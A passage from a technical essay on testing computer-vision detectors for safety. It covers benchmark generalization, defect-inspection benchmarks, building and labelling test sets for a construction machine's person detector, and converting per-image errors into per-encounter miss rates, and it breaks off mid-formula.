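Accuracy can fall even when new images closely resemble those in the benchmark. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers had used the original test set for years to choose between networks, so the published scores might have been too high. The team matched the new images to the originals as closely as possible, and accuracy still fell by 4% to 10%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to more networks and to ImageNet, a much larger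 benchmark. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

A network that was one percentage point ahead of another on the original test set was on average 1.7 points ahead on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points ahead on the new ImageNet images. If years of choosing networks on the same test set had caused the drop, these leads should have shrunk. The order of the networks also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that minute natural differences between two collections of images are enough to reduce accuracy.

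A building site differs from a benchmark by much more than that, and the construction machine has little margin for error. If it missed one encounter in 100, its miss rate would be about twelve times the limit of 8 in 10,000.

### Defect inspection and its benchmarks

Many industrial measurements concern defect inspection, in which a camera photographs each part on a production line and a network flags the parts that look wrong. Inspection is safety-relevant when a defect can injure somebody and no later step reliably finds it. A crack in a brake part qualifies, but a scratch on a housing usually doesn't. Any injury would happen after the part leaves the factory, so the hazard analysis has to start from the finished product. If one brake part in 10,000 has a crack and the inspection misses 2% of the cracked parts, two of every million parts produced leave the factory with a crack. The manufacturer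 must decide whether to accept that rate or add a second test, such as ultrasound.

Defects are rare and nobody can list them all in advance, so most methods train only on images of good parts. They give each new image an anomaly score, which is higher the more the image differs from the training images. The usual measure of their performance is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, which would be 50% for guessing.

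*A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) examines six popular image collections and finds problems in all of them. The DAGM images are computer-generated and show at most one defect each. The NEU collection of steel surfaces has no defect-free images, and the Severstal collection has no published labels for its test images. The two Kolektor collections come without details of camera and lighting, and the older one contains only 52 defective items. MVTec AD, which has since become the standard benchmark, includes hazelnuts and toothbrushes, and only a small part of it resembles industrial inspection of metal and plastic parts.

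Carvalho and colleagues also object that AUROC, like average precision, covers all thresholds at once. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) set alarm thresholds to limit false alarms on *ISP-AD* (2025), a collection of imperfect factory-floor images with realistically rare defects and small, faint flaws. It repeated each experiment with three random seeds. For one detector, AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006 between seeds, while the share of small defects that raised an alarm varied from 45.5% to 87.9%. A company that trained this detector once could not tell from the AUROC whether it would miss about one small defect in eight or more than half of them.

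### Beyond Academic Benchmarks

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons between research benchmarks and production images. Researchers from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel tested eleven methods on nine data sets. Half of the 50 product categories contain defects from real production, and half contain defects made in a laboratory.

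Besides AUROC, the team used an industry measure called PG2. It is the share of good parts that the system clears when the threshold is set so that 2% of defective parts pass as good. Parts that the system does not clear go to a human inspector. For each data set, the table lists the best result from eight methods trained on good parts, at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Data set | Products | Images | Defects | Best AUROC (%) | Best PG2 (%) |
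| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPDD | 6 metal parts | 1,346 | real | 96.8 | 82.8 |
| BTAD | 3 industrial products | 2,830 | real | 95.5 | 71.5 |
| SensumSODF | 2 kinds of pill | 2,180 | real | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| VisA | 12 objects, such as circuit boards | 10,821 | laboratory | 95.0 | 67.4 |
| Real-IAD (part) | 8 objects, such as plugs | 8,022 | laboratory | 93.2 | 46.3 |
| VAD | 1 product, over 20 types of defect | 5,000 | real | 88.0 | 27.6 |
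| VIADUCT (part) | 12 objects, such as screws | 2,723 | real | 86.5 | 53.5 |
| AeBAD-S | aero-engine blades | 2,159 | real | 84.8 | 38.7 |
| MVTec LOCO | 5 products, some with missing parts | 3,644 | laboratory | 84.3 | 30.4 |

On MVTec AD, leading methods exceed 99.9% AUROC. On VAD, the best PG2 is 27.6%, so 724 of every 1,000 good parts still go to the human inspector. The methods also rank differently on the two datasets. GLASS and SimpleNet, which excel on MVTec AD, reach an AUROC of only 79.2% and 69.7% on VAD, while PatchCore, an older and simpler method, reaches 88.0%. PatchCore uses a pretrained network to compute features of good parts, stores them, and measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest stored ones. Baitieva and colleagues conclude that the field has become biased towards MVTec AD.

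They then ran five experiments on problems that factories face. To test the effect of input size, they compared images of 128, 256 and 512 pixels on each side, using Real-IAD, BTAD and VAD. On Real-IAD, which has small defects, PatchCore's PG2 rose from 15.9% to 39.0% and then 56.6%. But on VAD the PG2 of RD4AD, a method that trains one network to reproduce the features of another, went from 12.9% to 20.1% and then fell to 8.8%. The researchers attribute such losses to large defects. Each feature in the network covers a fixed number of pixels, so at a higher resolution it covers a smaller piece of the part. (Their average PG2 for PatchCore at 512 pixels is 60.0%, but the results they list for the three data sets average 51.0%.)

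To test distribution shift, the researchers altered each test image from the same three data sets with one or two changes chosen from blur, noise, brightness, shadows, small rotations, cropping and perspective. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4% and its PG2 from 40.9% to 14.2%. RD4AD's average AUROC fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, with a PG2 of 2.0%, which is what random scores would give. These methods flag small deviations from the training images, including shadows. The researchers suggest that such sensitive methods could warn a factory that its lighting has drifted.

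They also used the photographs of aero-engine blades, in which the background, light or camera angle really had changed. Every method lost less with these real changes than with the artificial ones, although the products also differed. MMR, which was designed for such shifts, fell from 84.8% to 81.8%, and GLASS, which had the largest loss, fell from 72.7% to 55.6%. Neither set of results can be used to predict the loss in another factory.

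In the experiment on noisy training data, the researchers replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the "good" training images with defective ones, to imitate inspectors missing defects. At 16%, PatchCore's AUROC had dropped from 89.2% to 84.7% and SimpleNet's from 80.4% to 68.8%. InReaCh, a method made for unlabelled data, stayed near 79%, below PatchCore at every level. With 4% contamination, most methods became much better at recognising defective parts when 2% of the good ones were wrongly rejected, which puzzled the researchers. They had taken the defective images from the test set, so the test set changed along with the training data, which may partly explain the result.

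Supervised methods, which also train on defective images, gained little or nothing over PatchCore, which trains without them. With 1,000 defective training images from VAD, DevNet reached an AUROC of 89.0%, one point more than PatchCore. On the pills, DRA reached 87.8% with 50 defective images, while PatchCore reached 93.2%. The researchers suspect that the artificial defects some of these supervised methods add in training differ from real ones. DRA also ran on a smaller pretrained network than its rivals because no other version existed, so the comparison is not quite even.

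The last experiment concerns when to stop training. Many researchers report the highest test-set score reached during training, which inflates the result. Baitieva and colleagues instead set aside 10% of VAD's training data, with both good and defective parts, and stopped when the score on those images was best. SimpleNet's AUROC was 82.5% after 12 passes through the data, compared with 68.4% after 160. This weakens one of the paper's own findings, because much of SimpleNet's poor result on VAD came from training for too long, although it still scores below PatchCore. A factory starting a new production line often has no defective parts yet, so it can't choose the stopping point this way.

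The team recommends training for a fixed length when no separate validation data exist, using several difficult data sets instead of one, and choosing measures that reflect the consequences of each type of error. It also warns against cropping images to the centre, which raises scores on some benchmarks but leaves defects near the edge undetected.

### Changed lighting, and what larger models gain

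MVTec followed its MVTec AD benchmark with a harder one, MVTec AD 2. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods on the older benchmarks scored within one percentage point of each other, too close for a meaningful comparison. The new benchmark has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping rice grains and shiny cans. According to *SuperAD* (2025), it shows each product under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps. MVTec keeps the labels of the main test images secret, and in a 2025 competition it limited each account to two submissions a week, which made it harder to adjust a method to the test.

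The competition organisers used a pixel-level F1 score, which compares the pixels a method marks as defective with those that are actually defective. They scored the same scenes under the lighting used for training and under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. The last row of the table shows a later method, from 2026.

| Method | Familiar lighting (%) | Mixed lighting (%) | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
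| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| ISVL (winner in 2025) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5% |

PatchCore's score drops little because it was very low to begin with. The results of ISVL and SuperADD are more encouraging because they are both higher and more stable. Heckler-Kram and colleagues, who organised the competition, attribute much of the entries' progress to large pretrained networks and say that extensively altering the training images also helped. The competition did not separate the two effects. No entrant reported how much running time or memory its method needed, so the organisers ask whether such methods would be fast enough for a production line.

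*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB, uses a pretrained network with about 840 million weights, roughly 490 times as many as the solar-wafer network. It varies the brightness of the training images by up to 20% in either direction and keeps the same settings for all eight products. Its average score is good but would be of no use to a can manufacturer, because the score on the shiny cans falls from 11.6% to 0.4% when the lighting changes.

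How much a change in conditions matters also depends on what the company needs to know. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of the method that ISVL and other leading entries build on. Overexposure made almost no difference to either. Another lighting change lowered the first version's score by 5.1 points for recognising defective images and by 4.3 for locating the defects. The second version lost only 1.7 points for recognition but 9.3 for location. Under that change, a factory that only sorts out bad parts would prefer the second version, while one that uses the location to repair the part would prefer the first.

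The set-up includes camera angle as well as lighting. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides 120 images of each specimen, taken from different angles and under different lights, so that a tester can vary both.

### Detectors moved to new sites and sensors

When a detector is moved to another site, the background, the objects and often the camera change together. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measured the combined effect of such changes on detectors that find drones in thermal images. The researchers trained the same detector separately on each of several image collections and tested each version on all of them. On one collection, 3% of the reported drones were false when the detector had trained on that collection, and 76% when it had trained on others. Detectors trained on greyscale collections did badly on the LRDDv3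 collection, but a detector trained on LRDDv3 did well on two of the greyscale collections. The amount of training data alone did not explain the difference. A supplier's success in moving a detector from one site to another is therefore weak evidence that a move in the opposite direction, or to a third site, will succeed.

Part of such a drop may come from differences in the labels rather than the images. Collections name and divide their classes differently, as *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out. If one collection labels a man on a bicycle "person" and another labels him "rider", a detector trained on the first will be marked wrong on the second for sensibly answering "person". Before attributing the drop to the camera or the site, a company should match the class lists and measure how much of the drop remains.

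The experiment closest to the construction machine used simulated building sites and looked for vehicles and machinery instead of people. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) compared two detectors trained on road traffic, one for ordinary images and one for an event camera, a sensor that reports brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. In a sandy yard at night, dimming the floodlights to a tenth reduced the ordinary detector's AP from 11.1% to 0.3% and the event-camera detector's from 6.8% to 4.9%. In a yard full of reinforcing steel, the ordinary detector scored zero even in daylight, because the steel cages made it report one false box covering most of the image. In a tunnel, the ordinary detector did better than the event-camera detector.

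All these scores are low, partly because the simulated machines look unlike road vehicles. The ordinary detector never recognised the dump truck. The figures therefore can't predict losses on a real site, but they are useful for choosing conditions to test there. One such condition is the steel cages in the background, because the ODD in the previous section has entries for light and dirt but none for the background.

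### What a benchmark is still good for

A company cannot always use a benchmark to pick the best method, because the ranking of methods can change with the conditions. The re-created ImageNet test set suggests that rankings hold, and on the aero-engine blades the two best methods kept their places after the real changes. But *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) found a case where the ranking changed. It tested methods that look for missing or misplaced parts, first on clean images and then under varied recording conditions. On boxes of pushpins, SALAD's AUROC fell from 100.0% to 68.0%, below that of LogSAD, which went from 84.0% to 82.7%. The paper's own method, trained on altered images, fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%, and a version trained without alterations resembling those in the test still reached 99.0%.

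A likely reason for the disagreement is that the new ImageNet images posed the same kind of task as the old ones, whereas changed recording conditions test an ability that clean images barely test. The manufacturer of the construction machine can therefore use a benchmark to shortlist three or four detectors, preferably from different families, and then compare them on images from its own camera. The shortlist should include at least one large pretrained model if the processor can run it within the time limit.

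A benchmark can also help engineers check that they have installed a network correctly, because a score far below the published one suggests a mistake in the software. Rerunning it after quantisation shows whether compression has seriously reduced the network's overall performance, but not whether it has affected the detection of kneeling workers. Companies should read the benchmark's licence first, since some, such as MVTec AD 2's, forbid commercial use.

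## Building and labelling a test set for the product

Once the construction machine's manufacturer has shortlisted detectors, its engineers need images from the machine's own camera, first to choose a detector and then to judge whether it is good enough to sell. A single collection of images can't serve both purposes. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann summarises a review he co-wrote, published with the computing society ACM in 2021, which concludes that testing deep-learning vision networks requires several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose.

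The construction machine needs three test sets. The ordinary-use set contains encounters in the same proportions as at work, so the share the system misses estimates its miss rate in use. The hard-case set contains dangerous situations that the engineers derive from a list of hazards, however rare those situations are. Developers cannot access the sealed set until the final acceptance test.

Merging ordinary and hard cases produces a figure that describes neither. If the detector misses 1 of 1,000 ordinary encounters and 40 of 200 hard ones, its miss rate on the merged set is 3.4%, a figure that changes whenever somebody adds more hard cases. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a paper from the car supplier Bosch, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) warn against artificially inserting rare situations into data used to estimate performance.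 The test set in *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) is mixed in this way. The researchers picked its 25 videos by hand, with no formal criterion, to include particularly challenging scenes and many nights. This helps to tell good tracking methods from bad ones, which was their aim, but the score doesn't estimate how well a method works on an average day in the barn.

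### Where and when to record

The recordings should come from the camera, housing and image settings that the manufacturer will sell. Willers and colleagues recommend listing the factors in the ODD and their variations, adding mounting tolerances and predictable changes such as an ageing sensor, and then checking how often each variation occurs in the recordings. For the construction machine, the recordings should include cameras at 2.0 m and 2.6 m, and some with scratched lens covers. They should also cover a whole year, because a campaign from May to August contains no frost and hardly any work under floodlights.

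Staged walk-ins alone would misrepresent ordinary use, because people behave differently when they know they are being filmed. Volunteers from the manufacturer's office wear clean vests, walk upright and look at the machine. Recording real work avoids this but requires the site operator's consent and attention to the workers' privacy. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* that car companies unsure about privacy rules often leave out sensitive images, which makes the data less representative. It is better to settle the rules with the site before recording starts. The recorder should also run whenever the machine does, since a driver who has to switch it on will forget when he is busiest.

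### Drawing the ordinary-use set

At 20 seconds per image, a time limit that Heyn and colleagues give as an example, labelling all 1.44 million images from one working week would take 8,000 hours. The engineers therefore list every hour that the recording machines worked and draw hours at random. With 20 encounters an hour, 50 such hours contain about 1,000 encounters. (The next section works out how many are enough.)

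Someone must then find the encounters without using the detector under test. If the engineers search the recordings for the detector's boxes, they will leave out every encounter in which it returned none, and its measured miss rate will be close to zero however bad it is. Instead, a person can watch the video, or the workers can wear radio tags that log when they come within 10 m.

### Whether a representative set is possible at all

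Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in many fields nobody can collect a representative set of test images. They start from the target population, which is every image that the model could possibly receive. If there are N such images, and pᵢ is 1 when the model gets image i right and 0 when it doesn't, the true accuracy is

p̄ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ.

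N is far too large for testers to check every image, so they have to estimate p̄ from a sample. Random sampling selects images by chance, and any image in the population could be selected. Most people who collect image sets use quota sampling instead. They set quotas, such as 500 people by day and 500 at night, and fill them with whatever images they can get.

Quota sampling gives reliable estimates only under four conditions. On building sites, differences between the groups would have to explain why the team manages to record some encounters and not others, and the team would have to choose encounters within each group almost at random. The manufacturer would have to know from a reliable outside source how common each group is. The sites that never allow recording would also have to resemble those that do, which is hard to establish because nobody has recordings from the sites that refuse.

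Goldman and Tsotsos then calculate how wrong the measured accuracy can be. For a sample of n images, its mean squared error is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of pᵢ over the population (at most 1/4) and ρ is the correlation between an image being in the sample and the model getting it right. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. With any other selection ρ is unknown, and the sample itself can't reveal it. In the worst case n cancels out of the formula, so that collecting more images doesn't help. If ρ is 0.1, which social scientists consider small, a tester who labels half the population gets an estimate no better than one from 100 random images, with an average error of up to five percentage points. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was as accurate as a random sample of 10.

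They conclude that testers would need half of all possible images, but this depends on holding ρ at 0.1. The bound that gives the worst case also limits ρ² to n/(N − n), so a sample of less than about 1% of the population can't have a correlation of 0.1. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ can be at most 10⁻⁷. Their broader warning still holds, because a very small correlation can hide rare failures. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters a year and the detectors miss 10,000 of them. The manufacturer's test set of 10,000 encounters contains just one of these misses, because the recording team stayed at home in bad weather. The measured miss rate is then 0.01% instead of the true 1%, although the correlation is only 0.01.

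A safety requirement concerns the encounters that will happen on particular machines, not every image a camera could take. In the factory hall with the robot arm, a company could record all year and draw hours at random. The hall's size, cameras and staff are known, and the precision of a random sample depends on the number of encounters drawn, hardly at all on how many occurred. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this reasoning for their own example of a hospital that collects all its X-rays for a year. The collection serves as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. Using it for neighbouring hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

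The reply works for a fixed installation. It works less well for a known fleet, because some site operators will refuse to be recorded, and the refusals may come from the untidiest sites. Before the first sale there is no fleet to record, though the manufacturer can mount cameras on older machines of the same type. Goldman and Tsotsos are right about a retrofit kit sold through dealers to unknown buyers, because the machines can't be randomly sampled without a list of them, and nobody can make that list.

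They propose assessing how a model reaches its decisions and keeping it out of safety-critical uses until someone understands those decisions. They would trust a model that recognises a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape, but not one that recognises a ship by the water around it. They admit that people differ on what counts as reasonable. Willers and colleagues doubt that anyone can trace a network's output to causes a human would understand. Each explanation also applies to only one image, so the assessor has to choose which images to explain and faces the sampling problem again. Above all, understanding the decisions doesn't produce a rate to compare with 8 missed encounters in 10,000. The approach is still useful for finding faults. If an engineer discovers that the detector responds mainly to reflective strips, people without vests belong in the hard-case set.

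### Hard cases from a hazard list

A random sample contains few rare situations. A situation that occurs in 1 of 5,000 encounters has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, so the engineers have to think of such situations and stage them.

They can adapt a method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team from several disciplines combines each item of a plant with its parameters and a set of guide words. In the example given by *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the item is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guide words are "too much". The team then works out what would happen if the valve let too much through. The version for computer vision, CV-HAZOP, applies the idea to whatever can make an image hard to interpret. Its catalogue lists risks for vision algorithms, and *Engineering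 problems in machine learning systems* (2019) suggests using it to check the coverage of test data, by asking whether the data include every listed risk. For the construction machine, some entries might be:

| Item and parameter | Guide word | What can go wrong | Test case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamps, brightness | More | A lorry's headlights dazzle the camera and hide the person beside them | Walk-in beside headlights at dusk |
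| People, number | More | Post-processing takes two overlapping people for one and deletes a box | Two people approach in line, then one steps aside |
| Person, point of entry | Other than | A mechanic climbs off the machine and never crosses the 10 m line | Somebody climbs down and walks behind the machine |
| Ground, reflection | As well as | The detector draws its box around both the person and the reflection in a puddle, so the person seems closer | Walk-in behind a large puddle |
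| Background, contrast | Less | An orange vest is hard to see against an orange excavator | Walk-in in front of a second machine |

The list grows quickly, since ten items with five parameters and six guide words give 300 deviations, which form 44,850 pairs. The team therefore has to rank them by severity and frequency. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the ability of the analysts. Willers and colleagues consider it hardly possible to identify in advance every situation that is critical for a network, because even good analysts think in terms of people and lamps while the network processes pixel values. The team should therefore add to the list any miss that turns up in trials or accident reports.

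To work out how much a hard case adds to the miss rate in use, the engineers have to multiply the miss rate on that case by how often it occurs, which they can estimate from the ordinary-use set. If the detector misses 20% of people beside headlights, and 0.5% of encounters are with people beside headlights, these misses alone amount to 10 in 10,000 encounters, more than the limit of 8.

### Keeping test data apart from training data

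Many teams split their images at random, for instance 80% for training and 20% for testing. With video, this puts near-copies in both sets, so a network can score well by memorising the scene. Between two images taken 100 ms apart, a walking person moves 16 cm and the background hardly changes. The chance that both neighbours of a test image are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of the test images have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

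Near-copies also occur in collections of photographs. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, computes a 64-bit fingerprint for each image and groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central image's by at most 6 bits. After a random split, 75% of the test images had a member of their group in the training data. Assigning each group entirely to either the training or the test data reduced this to zero.

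Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, show how much the split between training and test images can matter for detecting people. They examined a public collection of 2,898 thermal drone images and inferred from the file numbering that the images came from 39 recordings. All 39 had images in both the published training and test sets. With this split, their small detector found 32.7% of the people. When they held out whole recordings for testing, it found 12.3% and raised more false alarms. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images that were later part of the test, and they can't attribute the whole difference to test images that nearly copy training images. In another collection, they found that 66 of 103 test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. Any company can check its own data for identical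 files in a few minutes.

The safest rule is to hold out whole sites, days and machines for the test set. Pictures from one site share a background and the crew's jackets, pictures from one day share light and mud, and pictures from one machine share any scratch on its camera. *TAO* (2020), a benchmark for tracking objects in video, has similar written rules for most of its sources. For example, all videos from one driving sequence, one uploader or one film go into the same part of the dataset.

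These rules can conflict. If an excavator moves from a training site to a test site, its scratched lens appears in both parts. The engineers can treat recordings as linked when they share a site, a machine or a crew, and keep every linked group together. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) also links recordings that look alike, judged by features from a pretrained network. On drone video, this method removed 98.5% of the near-copies that a random split had put on both sides. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because a similar comparison was used both to form the groups and to count the near-copies. In a rental fleet, the links may join all the recordings into one group. The manufacturer then needs extra recordings from machines and sites not used in training.

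Whether to hold out sites for testing depends on where the product will be used. Venkat and Anjali point out that tests on familiar recordings and tests on new ones measure different things. If engineers train the robot hall's detector on images from that hall, and it will only work there, a fair test uses images taken there on later days. The construction machine will go to sites that nobody has photographed, so its test must use images from sites that were not in the training data.

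Setting the confidence threshold requires as much care as training the weights. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds on one location for a target of 0.5 false alarms per image. At 15 new locations, a standard detector produced 0.87, and an earlier run with the same method exceeded the target by even more. The validation data should therefore come from several sites, none of which appears in the training or test data. Venkat and Anjali also publish a table listing which data influenced each part of their system, from the weights to the thresholds. A manufacturer that keeps such a table can later show that its test was independent.

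### How a 2% label error rate hides a 1% miss rate

Suppose the test recordings contain 10,000 real encounters and the detector misses 100 of them, or 1%. The annotators make 200 mistakes, or 2%. The measured miss rate depends on which mistakes they make:

| The 200 label errors | Labelled encounters | Counted misses | Measured miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators overlook people regardless of whether the detector finds them | 9,800 | 98 | 1.0% |
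| They overlook 90 of the 100 people the detector misses, and 110 others | 9,800 | 10 | 0.1% |
| They overlook all 100, and 100 others | 9,800 | 0 | 0% |
| They label 200 objects, such as jackets on a fence, as people, and the detector rightly ignores them | 10,200 | 300 | 2.9% |

The second row is more plausible than the first, because a figure in dark rainwear at dusk is hard for both annotators and detectors to spot. Automatic pre-labelling makes such shared errors more likely. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described annotators who trusted a labelling tool too much and simply approved its suggestions. If the tool contains a network similar to the one under test, people whom both networks miss will often stay unlabelled.

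Teams often recheck the images where the detector and the label disagree. This corrects errors such as a jacket on a fence labelled as a person, but it never finds a person whom both have overlooked, so it usually lowers the measured miss rate. A second annotator therefore also has to search a random sample of the supposedly empty recordings, without seeing the first annotator's labels or the detector's boxes. Watching the video helps, because movement often reveals a person who is invisible in a single frame. Staged walk-ins are easier to label correctly because the tester knows who was there.

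Agreement between annotators can also mislead. If two annotators label the same 1,000 images and each marks a person in 10 of them, but never in the same image, they agree on 980 images, or 98%, without agreeing on a single person. The useful figure is their agreement on images in which at least one of them marked a person, which here is zero.

### What to agree with an annotation supplier

None of the published automotive perception studies discussed here measures how often labels are wrong. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and sorted their accounts into 18 types of annotation error, from missing attributes to misaligned sensors. They removed any type mentioned three times or fewer, so the list may lack rare but dangerous errors. Heyn and colleagues asked participants in an industry workshop to vote on the most important annotation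 problems. Consistency came first with five of 31 votes, one more than correctness, and pixel precision got none. Both papers have a co-author from the annotation company Kognic. A company can use them to list problems to expect, but they are poor evidence of how common each problem is.

An interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues explained that labels become inconsistent because hundreds of annotators interpret the same instructions differently, so an object gets one class in one image and another in the next. For the construction machine, the lower edge of the box still has to be precise. If that edge is 10 pixels too high, a person 10 m away appears to be at about 10.7 m. A test that uses labels with this error can't reveal the same error in the detector.

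The interviews suggest several terms for a contract:

| Problem described in the interviews | Term for the construction machine |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions pass through several companies and reach the annotators incomplete or altered | The manufacturer gives its instructions directly to the annotators and answers their questions |
| Instructions run to 140 pages | A few pages, with a picture for each difficult case |
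| Nobody defined which pedestrians are "relevant" | Annotators label everyone, including people in cabs and people partly hidden |
| Annotators don't know what the labels are for | The instructions explain that overlooking a person is the worst error |
| No rule covers doubtful cases | Annotators mark them "unclear", and a second person decides |
| The supplier promises 95% accuracy and checks it by hand | The contract limits overlooked people per 10,000, and the manufacturer measures this with hidden control recordings |

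A labelling accuracy of 95% would allow 500 wrong labels in 10,000, while the detector may miss only 8 encounters. A tester can't confirm that limit unless the labellers overlook people much less often than the detector is allowed to. According to the interviewees in the study by Heyn and colleagues, the cost of annotation rises exponentially with quality but only linearly with quantity. The manufacturer can accept cheaper labels for some training images and spend more on the test set. It should also choose a supplier willing to revise the labelling instructions as difficult cases appear, since one carmaker reported that simply picking the cheapest bidder doesn't work for this kind of development.

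### When to retire a test set

When a team uses one test set to choose between versions, the winner's measured miss rate tends to be too low, especially when misses are few. Suppose five versions of a detector all have a true miss rate of 1%, and the team tests them on the same 1,000 encounters. Each version misses 10 on average, but if their misses are unrelated, the best of the five will typically miss only six. The team then ships a detector with a measured miss rate of 0.6% and a true rate of 1%. Years of reusing ImageNet's test set seemed to do little harm, but classifiers make many errors on it, so a few lucky images barely change the result. In a safety test with only ten expected misses, four lucky encounters lower the measured miss rate by 40%.

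Engineers can use the ordinary-use and hard-case sets repeatedly during development, as long as nobody quotes the results as proof of safety. Someone outside the development team should choose the sites for the sealed set, keep its images and labels, and write down the pass mark before the test. If the detector fails and the developers study its misses to repair it, the sealed set becomes development data, and the next attempt needs a new one. A company would therefore be wise to record enough sites for two or three sealed sets at the start.

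A test set can also become outdated without anyone using it. New protective clothing, a camera update or a machine with a longer boom changes the images, so the manufacturer has to record new ones, at least for the affected conditions. Hard cases from the old set remain useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back a fault. If someone finds wrong labels, the team should correct them in a new, numbered version of the set and rerun every detector it wants to compare. Correcting only the labels that counted against the team's preferred detector would bias the comparison.

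## Choosing measures and working out how many tests are enough

Once they have a labelled test set, the construction machine's engineers need a figure they can compare with their limit of 8 missed encounters in 10,000. Most evaluation software reports mean average precision (mAP) by default, but mAP can rise while the machine becomes more dangerous.

### How mAP can rise while the danger grows

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector with many new images of vehicles and distant people. They then test both versions on the same images, which contain 1,000 labelled people:

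| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP for vehicles | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AP for people | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| mAP | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| People beyond 10 m missed at the product's threshold | 320 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| People within 10 m missed at the product's threshold | 4 of 200 | 12 of 200 |

The new version has a higher mAP, and even a higher AP for people, but it misses three times as many of the people the machine could hit. The mAP weights vehicles and people equally, and the AP for people includes more distant people than close ones. Both measures also include results at confidence thresholds that the product never uses.

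mAP also has no pass mark, as Kognic's *Common Sense* points out. The company proposes that annotators roughly outline the objects a system must detect in a scene and the areas it must report as empty, so that each outline becomes a test the system passes or fails. Kognic sells annotation, so it has an interest in the idea, but the tests do cover false alarms as well as misses. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions (reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), warns that metrics reduce information and can obscure safety issues, and advises using several.

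### From missed images to missed encounters

To get from mAP to a usable figure, the engineers can fix the confidence threshold at the value used in the product, count only people, and separate the results by distance. Distance matters because it determines how late a warning can come. If the machine reverses at 5 km/h towards a worker standing 10 m away, the system has about 5 s to warn the driver, given the reaction and braking times assumed earlier. If the worker first becomes visible at 4 m, it has only 0.9 s.

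Next, the engineers count encounters instead of images. An encounter counts as missed if the component detects the person in neither of the first two images, because any warning then comes late. They should also record how long the delay is. If 20 of 1,000 encounters produce a late warning and 5 produce none, the miss rate is 2.5%, but the 5 without a warning are more dangerous. When a person and machine approach each other at 3.0 m/s, each further image uses up 0.3 m of the 2.3 m safety margin, so a warning that is three images late may still prevent the accident.

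The miss rate per encounter can't be calculated from the miss rate per image alone, because it also depends on whether errors in successive images are independent. A detector with 95% recall per image misses a person in 5% of images. If its errors are independent, the probability that it misses the person in three consecutive images is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If they are fully dependent, so that a person missed once is missed every time, the probability is still 5%, 400 times higher.

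The construction machine has only two images. If the miss rate per image is p and the correlation between the two misses is r, the probability of missing both is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.05, this gives 0.25% if the errors are independent and 2.6% if their correlation is 0.5. Both exceed the limit of 0.08%. Even a detector that misses only 2% of images would meet the limit only if the correlation stayed below about 0.02, which is hardly plausible for two pictures of the same person taken 100 ms apart.

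*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows both the use and the danger of such a conversion. The aircraft system in that paper processes 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. Failure therefore takes at least seven misses, and if the misses are independent its probability is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

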